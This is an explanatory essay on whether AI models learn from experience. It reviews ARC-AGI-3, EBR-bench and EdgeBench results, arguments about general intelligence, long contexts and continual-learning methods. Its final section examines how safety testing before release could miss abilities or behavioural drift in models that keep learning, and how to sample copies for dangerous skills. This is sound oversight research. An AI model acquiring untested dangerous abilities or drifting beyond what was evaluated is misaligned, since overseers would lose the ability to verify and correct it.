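Harnesses like these make it harder to tell what the model contributed. In the foundation's early tests, a harness built with a few public games in mind raised Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at zero on another. Zeng and colleagues also reran the games on which their system scored below 80 and kept the better result. Scores from the provider set-up are stronger evidence of general ability because that set-up contains no strategies for these games.

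Astra needed remarkably little experience. At maximum effort in the provider set-up, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. But it used a lot of computation. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

It is harder to judge how novel the games were for Astra. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones because it believes that developers' training data densely covered its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3, for example, used the correct colour for each number in those puzzles, although the prompt did not include the colour code. A developer could likewise generate thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. ARC Prize did not report whether OpenAI had done so. It noted that the games,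 unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and a definite goal, and said that it does not regard Astra as artificial general intelligence.

### Ten plays of an obscure board game

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person at most about 20 minutes. The research group Epoch AI wanted a game that takes many hours to master, so it chose Earthborne Rangers, a little-known card game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes the current rules of the test. An agent plays the first five in-game days ten times, and each play would take an experienced person two to four hours. The agent has the rulebook and a tool for looking up cards, but it has to discover the 21 objectives for itself. It can also keep a folder of notes, which is its only way to retain specific facts when compaction shortens its context. The score is the better of the last two plays.

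Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported the first results. Over 30 plays, the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed roughly flat and far below an expert's 20 objectives. Part of the difficulty was a mechanic called fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 and gets about 5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got fewer than 8.

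The agents also explored very little. Players build a deck before each play, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. With most of their plays reserved for practice, the agents could have tried many of the 32 broad types of deck, but each model used its favourite type in at least half of its practice plays. A strategy guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor notes were not the whole problem. (A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.)

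### Separating a better start from learning

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. Epoch AI attributed this to higher scores from the first play onward, with no sign that the newer models learned faster. For example, a model that improves from 4 on its first play to 9 on its tenth has learned from practice, while a model that scores 12 on both has not, even though it plays better.

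Later in July, Epoch AI introduced a measure that separates the two:

learning score = (best of the last two plays out of ten) − (best of two plays without practice)

In the runs without practice, the agent is told that both plays count and that it should do its best from the start. Runs with and without practice are both scored on the better of two plays, so luck helps both equally. At first, the learning scores were either indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the 21 objectives with ten plays than with two, and other frontier models completed two to three more.

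The July headline is therefore out of date, but the size of the improvement is less certain. Epoch AI gave no margin of error with the October figures, had by then cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five, and reported the gain of five for only one setting. It is also unclear what the agents learned. They have to discover which objectives count, so they could score higher with practice just by learning where to look, without getting better at managing fatigue or building decks. Remembering where the objectives are is still learning from experience, but it would be less useful in another game.

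GPT-6 Astra's results show why the total score can mislead. It got a perfect score on over half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's page on Benjamin Ou, a co-author of the benchmark. The best human player had used the same card, and earlier models had played it without realising its potential. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it bypassed much of the game, including fatigue. Finding this strategy was an achievement, but a model that spotted it while reading the card list could score 21 on its first play and have a learning score of zero. The ban made no significant difference for several other strong models.

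The human comparison comes from 15 people, two of whom dropped out early. The benchmark's creators recruited them through personal and professional networks, and Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. The best human score is a perfect 21, and since Astra's release the strongest models have averaged above the median participant. Some participants already knew the game, so the group isn't typical of beginners. Their learning scores compare their first two plays with their last two. Participants knew the first plays wouldn't count, which could exaggerate their progress, although Epoch AI saw nobody waste those plays.

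Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, praised the game but doubted that the set-up gave models a fair chance at continual learning, meaning lasting gains in skill after training. The auditors found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of strategy. They recommended regular reorganisation of the notes, warnings before compaction and many more plays. Epoch AI declined the first two because it regards organising notes and coping with compaction as part of the ability it wants to measure. It had tried runs of 18 plays, but dropped them because the extra practice cost a lot and had little effect. It agreed that models could probably learn more than the benchmark shows. The scores therefore reflect a model combined with simple memory tools, and better tools might raise them.

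### Twelve hours on one task

In July 2026, the same month that Epoch AI published its flat curves, ByteDance's research group Seed published curves that rose steadily. *EdgeBench* (2026) collects 134 long tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. On the tasks for which the researchers recorded human effort, experts needed 57 hours on average. An agent can run its own tests without limit. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which checks the work against hidden criteria and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis.

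The researchers recorded the best score each agent had reached by time t. Individual tasks produced jagged curves with long plateaus and sudden jumps, but the average over all 134 tasks was smooth and closely followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S_max is the level where the curve flattens, t_mid is when it reaches half that level, and β sets how steeply it rises. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest to within a point for all five models. But other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one, so the data are not strong evidence for this particular formula.

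*EdgeBench* derives the formula from a picture of learning in which every solved part of a task makes related parts easier. If x is the share solved so far, progress per unit of log time is then proportional to x(1 − x), which leads to the S-shape above. But an agent that learns nothing can produce the same curve. Suppose it just keeps trying, and succeeds on a given task at a constant rate of p per hour. The chance that it has succeeded by time t is 1 − e^(−pt). Now let p vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/τ. The average over all tasks is

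∫₀^∞ (1 − e^(−pt)) τe^(−τp) dp = t / (t + τ) = 1 / (1 + τ/t)

This is the EdgeBench formula with S_max and β equal to 1 and t_mid equal to τ. The best score so far can never fall, and repeated guessing raises it, so the shape of the curve can't show that an agent is learning.

A rising best score does not by itself prove learning, so the researchers gave Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate two-hour runs on 17 tasks. They deleted everything between the separate runs and kept the best result. The continuous run scored 43.0 points and the separate runs 36.1. Carrying something over from earlier work therefore added about seven points, but most of the score didn't depend on it.

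Even those seven points mix the effect of learning with the effect of saved work, because the continuous agent kept its half-finished work along with its feedback and reasoning. A carpenter with 12 hours to build a table will get further than one who has to start again every two hours, even if neither learns anything about carpentry. To isolate the effect of learning, the researchers would have had to delete the agent's work while keeping its feedback and reasoning.

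One run shows how feedback can direct a search. GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the published analysis of the first gravitational-wave signal, and its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the best score by at least a tenth of a point. The largest jump came after the judge's separate marks showed that the motion of the source was the weakest part. The agent concentrated on that part, and within 17 submissions the mark for it rose from 64.2 to 89.0. It used results to decide what to try next rather than guessing blindly, but the test doesn't measure whether it would do a second analysis of this kind any better.

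### The claim that learning speed doubles

*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. The researchers picked 18 tasks on which models scored similarly on their first attempt, at about 7 points, and measured how much each model's score rose in two hours. This gain grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved on their previous best score, though these models didn't always submit more often.

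Choosing tasks with similar starting scores is a sensible way to remove the advantage of a better start, but it can't remove all the advantages of greater prior ability. Two programmers may both fail at their first attempt, but the more experienced one will still fix the program sooner. First scores near the bottom of the scale could also hide large differences in knowledge until the agents had working code. The trend is good evidence that newer agents improve their work much faster within a task, but weaker evidence that they have become better at learning itself. It also covers only 18 tasks and less than a year.

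### Why the three tests disagreed

GPT-5.5 took all three tests. It scored 0.43 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and made no progress over 30 plays of Earthborne Rangers, but on EdgeBench its score rose from 36.8 to 48.4 points between the second and twelfth hours. The tests differ in several ways that could explain these mixed results.

| | ARC-AGI-3 | EBR-bench | EdgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length for a person | Up to about 20 minutes per game | 2–4 hours per play | 57 hours per task on average |
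| Feedback | A new screen after every action | Results of each turn, and objectives completed during a play | The agent's own tests and a judge's marks |
| Closeness to training data | Designed to be unlike existing games | Obscure game with rules in English | Mostly familiar professional fields |
| Retained by the agent | Notes, or full reasoning, within one game | Notes and summaries, but each play starts afresh | Notes, context and the unfinished work |

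Feedback probably matters a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so an agent can establish a rule with a single well-chosen move. In Earthborne Rangers, a play involves hundreds of decisions and some luck with the cards, so the agent may not be able to tell which decision caused a poor result. It must also use one of its few practice plays to test a new deck. On EdgeBench, a failed idea does little harm, because the agent can return to its best version and try something else.

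Agents also do better on familiar kinds of work. *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance Seed's shorter account of the same work, states that experts built more than 90 per cent of the tasks from scratch, so the exact problems were new. But the agents had been trained on a great deal of code and science and could recognise a sensible next step. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 often went wrong by applying what it had learned about other games.

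Keeping more in context doesn't always help. On EdgeBench, letting Opus 4.8 keep a million tokens in its context instead of 200,000 raised its score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. On EBR-bench, Claude Fable 5 lost 11.9 percentage points when compaction began at 250,000 tokens instead of near the model's context limit, while GPT-5.5 gained 13.3. A longer record contains more of what happened, but a model may find it harder to pick out what matters. Similarly, Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse when its prompt included more of Lampinen and colleagues' articles.

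All three tests also start each new run with empty notes. An agent could easily keep its notes and read what it had written about one card game before playing another, but none of these experiments tried that. They therefore measure how well an agent improves at its current task, not whether its experience would help with the next one.

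## Arguments about general intelligence

The same model can be evidence both for and against artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with the breadth and flexibility of human thought. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical successful player, but without its record of those games it would have to learn them again. Whether that counts as general intelligence depends on how much weight one gives to breadth, novelty, how much experience is needed and how long the learning lasts. Most well-known arguments rely on one or two of these and neglect the others.

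### Taking on any task that someone can describe

Two computer scientists made an early case that AGI already exists. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), argue roughly as follows:

1. A narrow AI system performs only the tasks that its engineers chose and trained it for.
2. In-context learning lets a language model perform tasks that a user describes or demonstrates, including ones its designers never imagined.
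3. A system that can do this has the essential property of general intelligence, even if it makes many mistakes.
4. The leading language models are therefore the first, flawed examples of AGI.

In "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" (2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig compare large language models to ENIAC, the 1945 computer, which was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program. They argue that the models are general in five ways: they cover many topics, perform many tasks, handle several kinds of input and output, work in many languages, and can follow new instructions.

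The argument is convincing about the breadth of tasks a model can do, but less so about novel tasks, because a model can't necessarily do every task a user can describe. One of its examples is a request for "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "fast" and "slow". The word is new, but opposites and letter counts are familiar. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 had a full description of every task but met all the criteria on fewer than a quarter of them. Descriptions let a model attempt more tasks, but researchers have to test it to find out how many it can do.

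The comparison with ENIAC also leaves out learning. ENIAC was general because its operators could set it up for different programs, and it didn't have to learn any of them from examples.

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues in *Nature* (February 2026), reached the same conclusion from a different starting point, the intelligence of individual people. Chen and colleagues argued that individual humans have general intelligence, that we credit them with it because of what they can do, and that language models have it by the same standard because they now do the same kinds of things about as well. According to a summary by Erika Johnson for the University of California, the comment requires breadth across several fields and real competence within them. It sorts the evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation, expert work such as olympiad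 medals, and revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues held that models had met the first two, and that few humans meet the third.

They also reject several requirements that critics impose. They argue that models can make things up and still be intelligent, since people have false memories, and that a system doesn't need an able body, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They regard demands for instant learning as commercial standards that individual humans don't meet. Whether a model retains what it learns, and how much experience it needs to learn it, are therefore largely irrelevant to their conclusion. They have a point about retention, since a person with anterograde amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation, and few people would deny that such a person has general intelligence.

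The argument is weaker where it assumes that the same behaviour is equally good evidence of general intelligence in people and machines. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves note that when a person passes a law exam, we can assume they have a wide range of related abilities that the exam didn't test. A model's score tells us less about its other abilities, they explain, because a developer may have tuned the model to the exact types of question on the exam.

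Chen and colleagues criticise sceptics whose hypotheses "retreat before each new success". This objection is fair to raise against sceptics who can't say what would change their minds, but it is weaker against those who name a test in advance and accept the result.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that high skill at a task doesn't show that a system can generalise, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He concluded that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard the generalisation was.

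Suppose two systems both label 95 per cent of new reviews correctly as "plim" or "dask", but one needed four labelled reviews to learn the task and the other needed 4,000. The first looks more intelligent if only labelled reviews count, but it may have been trained on a trillion words beforehand, while the second had no prior training. Comparing them requires deciding how to count those words, and there is no agreed way to do so.

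ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a model gets within a game, so its scores would not account for any practice on similar games during training.

Before any test results were available, ARC Prize expected AI to remain less efficient than humans, even on games it could finish. Astra's results refuted that expectation. ARC Prize reports that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays with about as few actions as a person. This is strong evidence about how much experience a model needs, at least within a game.

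ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard after Astra's success, which it calls meaningful progress towards generalisation. However, no finite test can cover "any skill". ARC Prize looks for tasks that people find easy and AI finds hard, and designs a new test when models master the last one. These tests can show that a gap remains, but failing to find a gap would not prove that none exists.

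Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would rather stop trying to measure intelligence. They found that models with higher scores on the earlier ARC tests were not reliably the ones that users preferred or that did best on practical tasks. They propose measuring generality directly, as the average score over a wide range of tasks:

E(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here Q is the distribution from which the tasks t come, and f_M(t) is the score of model M on task t, between 0 and 1. Since two models can have the same average and fail on very different tasks, Dhar and colleagues add a second measure. Let ψ(h) be the model's average score on tasks of difficulty h, and let h̄ be the average difficulty weighted by those scores. Their measure of generality is 1/S, where

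S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

This measure of generality is high when the tasks a model solves are close together in difficulty. But a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores 3.5, while one that solves every task up to difficulty 10 scores 0.11. The measure is therefore misleading without a separate measure of ability.

Average performance over many tasks is a sensible criterion for choosing a model for practical use, but it measures breadth and provides little evidence about adaptation.

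### Whether apparent new abilities are just in-context learning

Some researchers accept that models do well on many tasks but explain this more modestly. In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2024) looked at abilities that seem to appear only in large models. They argue that if a model succeeds because its prompt contains examples, its success is not evidence of a separate ability such as reasoning.

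Lu and colleagues tested 20 models on 22 tasks, both with five examples in the prompt and with none. Earlier work had called 14 of the tasks emergent. They counted an ability as emergent only if a large model scored above chance and smaller models' scores did not predict that result. Without examples or instruction tuning, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 clearly met this standard on only two tasks, one about the grammar of nonsense words and one about knowledge of Hinduism. On two more, it beat chance by less than 5 per cent. Lu and colleagues concluded that no emergent reasoning ability remained once they had removed in-context learning.

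Lu and colleagues' own results support a narrower conclusion. GPT-3 beat chance on 13 of the 22 tasks without any examples, but they didn't count nine of these as emergent because smaller models' scores had predicted the result. One of the nine tasks consists of questions about social situations. Lu and colleagues checked 50 of these questions by hand and judged that none could be answered from memory alone. So the experiment shows that abilities mostly grew gradually with size, not that they were absent without examples.

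In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues studied models trained to follow instructions, which can do many tasks without demonstrations. They compared Flan-T5-large, a small instruction-trained model that received no demonstrations, with GPT-J, a larger model without instruction training that received five. On 16 of the 21 tasks, either both models clearly beat chance or neither did. Lu and colleagues suggest that instruction training teaches a model to use an instruction as it would use demonstrations, which they call implicit in-context learning.

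This is plausible, but the overlap is weak evidence for it. Two students who learned mathematics in different ways tend to fail the same exam questions, because some questions are harder than others. A better test would be to ablate the attention heads that a model needs to learn from demonstrations and check whether the model also gets worse at following instructions.

Even if Lu and colleagues are right about the mechanism, an ability that depends on in-context learning could still be very general if in-context learning is itself very general. They assume that it is limited when they use the word "just" in their title.

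### Extrapolation guided by the prompt

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, argue that in-context learning is limited. They first reject the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only produce the most likely continuation of a text. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a capable model answers 12, although 11 is far more common after "8 + 3 =", because it has picked up the rule a + b + 1 from the two examples.

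In their view, the prompt directs the model to relevant patterns from its training, which the model then extends to the case at hand. They call this context-directed extrapolation. To describe its limits, they use a scale from education research that runs from remembering through understanding and applying to creating, and they place language models at understanding. A student at that level can recognise a verb after a lesson about verbs, whereas a linguist who works out the parts of speech in an unknown language is applying knowledge, because nobody has pointed out which generalisation to use.

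Critics of the claim that these models have general intelligence cite tasks that people find fairly easy. In one study, the best models scored 0.4 at spotting social blunders in short stories, while children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82. In a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, people solved 78 per cent of the problems and GPT-4 at most 35.6 per cent. When the researchers replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words but kept the puzzles' structure, GPT-4's success rate fell to zero without examples and to 2 per cent with one. Models also did worse at arithmetic in base 9 than in base 10.

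These results show that familiar wording and familiar versions of a task helped those models a great deal, but the models are now obsolete. The general argument also has a gap. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues point out that what a model learned in training is important in every leading theory of in-context learning, whether Bayesian or based on gradient descent. But every learner, including a person, needs some prior assumptions to infer a rule from a few examples. Chollet built his first test around assumptions that humans seem to have from birth. Reliance on prior knowledge therefore can't separate extrapolation from general learning.

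The two views make different predictions about unfamiliar tasks. If models only extrapolate, their performance should fall as the relevant training data become scarcer, even when the rule is no more complicated, and extra experience with the task should help little. A general learner might need more examples or attempts, but it should eventually learn the task. The cleanest experiment would remove a whole family of tasks from a large model's training data and measure how much experience the model needed to learn one of them. Researchers have done this with small networks, but only the developer of a leading model could do it with that model.

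ARC-AGI-3 is the closest thing to such a test that outsiders have. The player receives no examples or instructions and must work out which generalisation to make, which looks very much like what Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues call applying. Astra's near-perfect score is hard to reconcile with their claim that in-context learning would always limit models to tasks that closely resemble the examples a user provides.

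They could reply that its training may have included similar games, and they say that their paper doesn't fully cover agents. But they accept evidence of applying only if neither memory nor context-directed extrapolation could explain it. Unless they limit how far extrapolation can reach, no result would meet that condition. The milder claim, that training data strongly affect what a model learns easily, has held up much better. In experiments by Lampinen and Ghosh and their colleagues, nonsense names and rare symbols made learning from the prompt harder.

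### Whether a useful worker has to keep learning

All these arguments are about what a model can do in a single session. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), thinks they leave out the main obstacle. He employs video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. He has tried using language models for simple jobs such as finding the best clips in a transcript. He rates their work at about seven out of ten, but he can't coach them to improve as he would an employee.

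Patel argues more generally that much of a worker's value in most jobs comes from what they learn after they are hired. Current models don't build up this kind of knowledge, so he doubts that they will change the world very much until they can.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave him two replies. First, training gives a model far more knowledge than any person has, which may be enough to make up for learning less on the job. Second, the model does learn within its context, and a context of a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. He describes this in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job. He thinks the two together may be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he isn't sure.

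His main example is programming. A new employee may need six months to learn a large body of code, whereas a model can read it into its context. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is already a written record of what the worker needs to know, and few other jobs have such a record.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how much knowledge of a job is, or could be, written down. Part of it is about whether a model can use such a record, and here the results from Earthborne Rangers support Patel, since most leading models improved only a little with practice even though they could keep notes. Patel's claim is also about economic value, which is separate from general intelligence, as the person with amnesia would also struggle to keep a job as a video editor.

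### Fitting months of experience into a prompt

Epoch AI calculated how long a context would need to be to hold a worker's experience. If a screenshot takes 250 tokens and the system records two per second, an hour of work takes 1.8 million tokens. Text takes far fewer. Epoch AI estimated that a person reads about 30,000 tokens in a working day and thinks another 60,000, assuming people think as fast as they talk. The table uses a rounded-up figure of 100,000 tokens a day.

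| Context length | Continuous screen recording | Days of reading and thinking, as text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 minutes | 10 |
| 40 million tokens | 22 hours | 400 |
| 10 billion tokens | 231 days | 100,000 |

Patel's editor would need something between the two, since video editing depends heavily on what is on the screen. Epoch AI estimated that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year, a rate that would turn one million tokens into ten billion in under three years. Patel saw much slower progress, with contexts growing from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to 128,000 in GPT-4 Turbo and then staying in roughly the same range for two years.

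Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem. The model has to store keys and values for every token at every layer. With GPT-3's design, at two bytes per number, this would take about 4.7 megabytes per token, or 4.7 terabytes for a million tokens. Newer designs need much less memory, but long contexts are still expensive. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take in ten million tokens but didn't release it because it was too expensive.

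A long context is also useful only if the model can find the relevant information in it. Epoch AI notes that models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes went badly wrong long before their contexts were full. Users often start a new chat because a model keeps returning to an earlier mistake. Amodei attributes some of these problems to developers training models on shorter contexts than they later offered to customers.

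Another objection is that people can't put much of their skill into words, so a written record would leave it out. Epoch AI suggests storing such knowledge as learned keys and values instead of text. This is essentially a trained prefix, so it could probably hold an editor's preferences and much of what has worked before. It would be less reliable for a skill that needs operations the model lacks.

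### Moving what the prompt taught into the weights

The alternative is to let the weights change. The usual danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys older skills. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, propose alternating between taking in new material and a "sleep" phase with no new input.

The network has several blocks of weights that change at different speeds. Fast blocks hold recent material, and slow ones hold older knowledge. Before updating a fast block, the system adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block and trains only these, so that the enlarged model gives the same outputs as the old one. The slower block's existing weights don't change, which protects what they store. The system then updates the fast block.

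In the second part of the sleep phase, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts about the recent material. The system trains a separate copy of the model on each text it selects and rewards the model if that copy improves.

One experiment had models learn facts from 200 passages and then answer 974 questions without seeing the passages again.

| Method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9 |
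| Fine-tuning on the passages | 32.0 |
| SEAL, an earlier method that trains on text the model writes | 43.2 |
| Sleep | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 36.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning achieved almost nothing. Most of the benefit of sleep came from dreaming, which fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a model learns facts better when it also trains on inferences from them. The lead over SEAL was only three points, and even with the best method, the model was wrong more than half the time.

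In a more direct test of persistence, models learned to translate Kalamang and Manchu into English, one after the other. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of what it had gained. With three stages of consolidation, the sleeping model did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. A model trained with standard fine-tuning forgot at least one of the two languages.

This is a real advance in the area where in-context learning does worst, but learning two languages is far less than learning a job over six months. The models were also small, with eight billion weights or fewer in the experiments on facts, puzzles and mathematics. On ARC puzzles, sleep scored 80 per cent against 72.5 for SEAL, but the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had first removed those that the model couldn't solve under standard conditions. In February, Amodei said there was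 a good chance that continual learning would be solved within a year or two. In October, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed models as largely static.

### Testing a model that changes after release

Behrouz and colleagues argue that a system of this kind has no separate training and testing periods, because it never stops learning. That would undermine a common safety practice. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it and rely on the results afterwards because the weights don't change. If the weights do change, the model may gain abilities that nobody tested for, and its behaviour may drift.

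Amodei raised this problem in a *New York Times* interview with Ross Douthat in February 2026. He said that fixed weights have made safety easier because every copy in use is the same agent, even though it meets a huge variety of situations. Continual learning, he added, would bring new alignment problems, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended. He doubts that continual learning is necessary, so he suggested that the world might make AI safer by agreeing not to use it. He was sceptical that such a treaty would work but didn't dismiss the idea. In the same month, he told Patel that Anthropic was working on continual learning.

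His two positions are also in tension. If a long context can substitute for months of learning on the job, it can also change what a model can do and how it behaves, even when its weights are fixed. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra did far better with the same weights when the software preserved more of its reasoning. If the skill had been dangerous, a test without that memory would have badly underestimated it.

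In-context learning and prompt tuning do have practical advantages over changing a model's weights. An operator can delete a context, and can read it if it consists of text. Changes to weights are hard to interpret, and if all users share the same weights, something learned from one user could affect everybody. Learned keys and values fall in between, because an operator can delete them easily but can't read them.

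Giving each customer separate weights would avoid the sharing but make testing harder. If one copy in 500 picks up a dangerous skill, testers who examine 50 copies at random have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding an affected copy. They would do better to measure how quickly the original model acquires such a skill from relevant material, and to repeat the tests after it has been in use. The same applies to a model with fixed weights and a long memory.

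Lu and colleagues draw a more reassuring conclusion. They see no evidence of an existential threat in current abilities. They argue that the serious danger would come from abilities that appear unpredictably, and that in-context learning is predictable and under the user's control. They accept that people can misuse models and that future systems may differ. But if a model shows an ability only after five examples, anyone who can supply those examples can use it. The claim of user control is also weaker for agents. In ARC-AGI-3, no user supplied any demonstrations, and Astra filled its context with the results of actions it had chosen itself.
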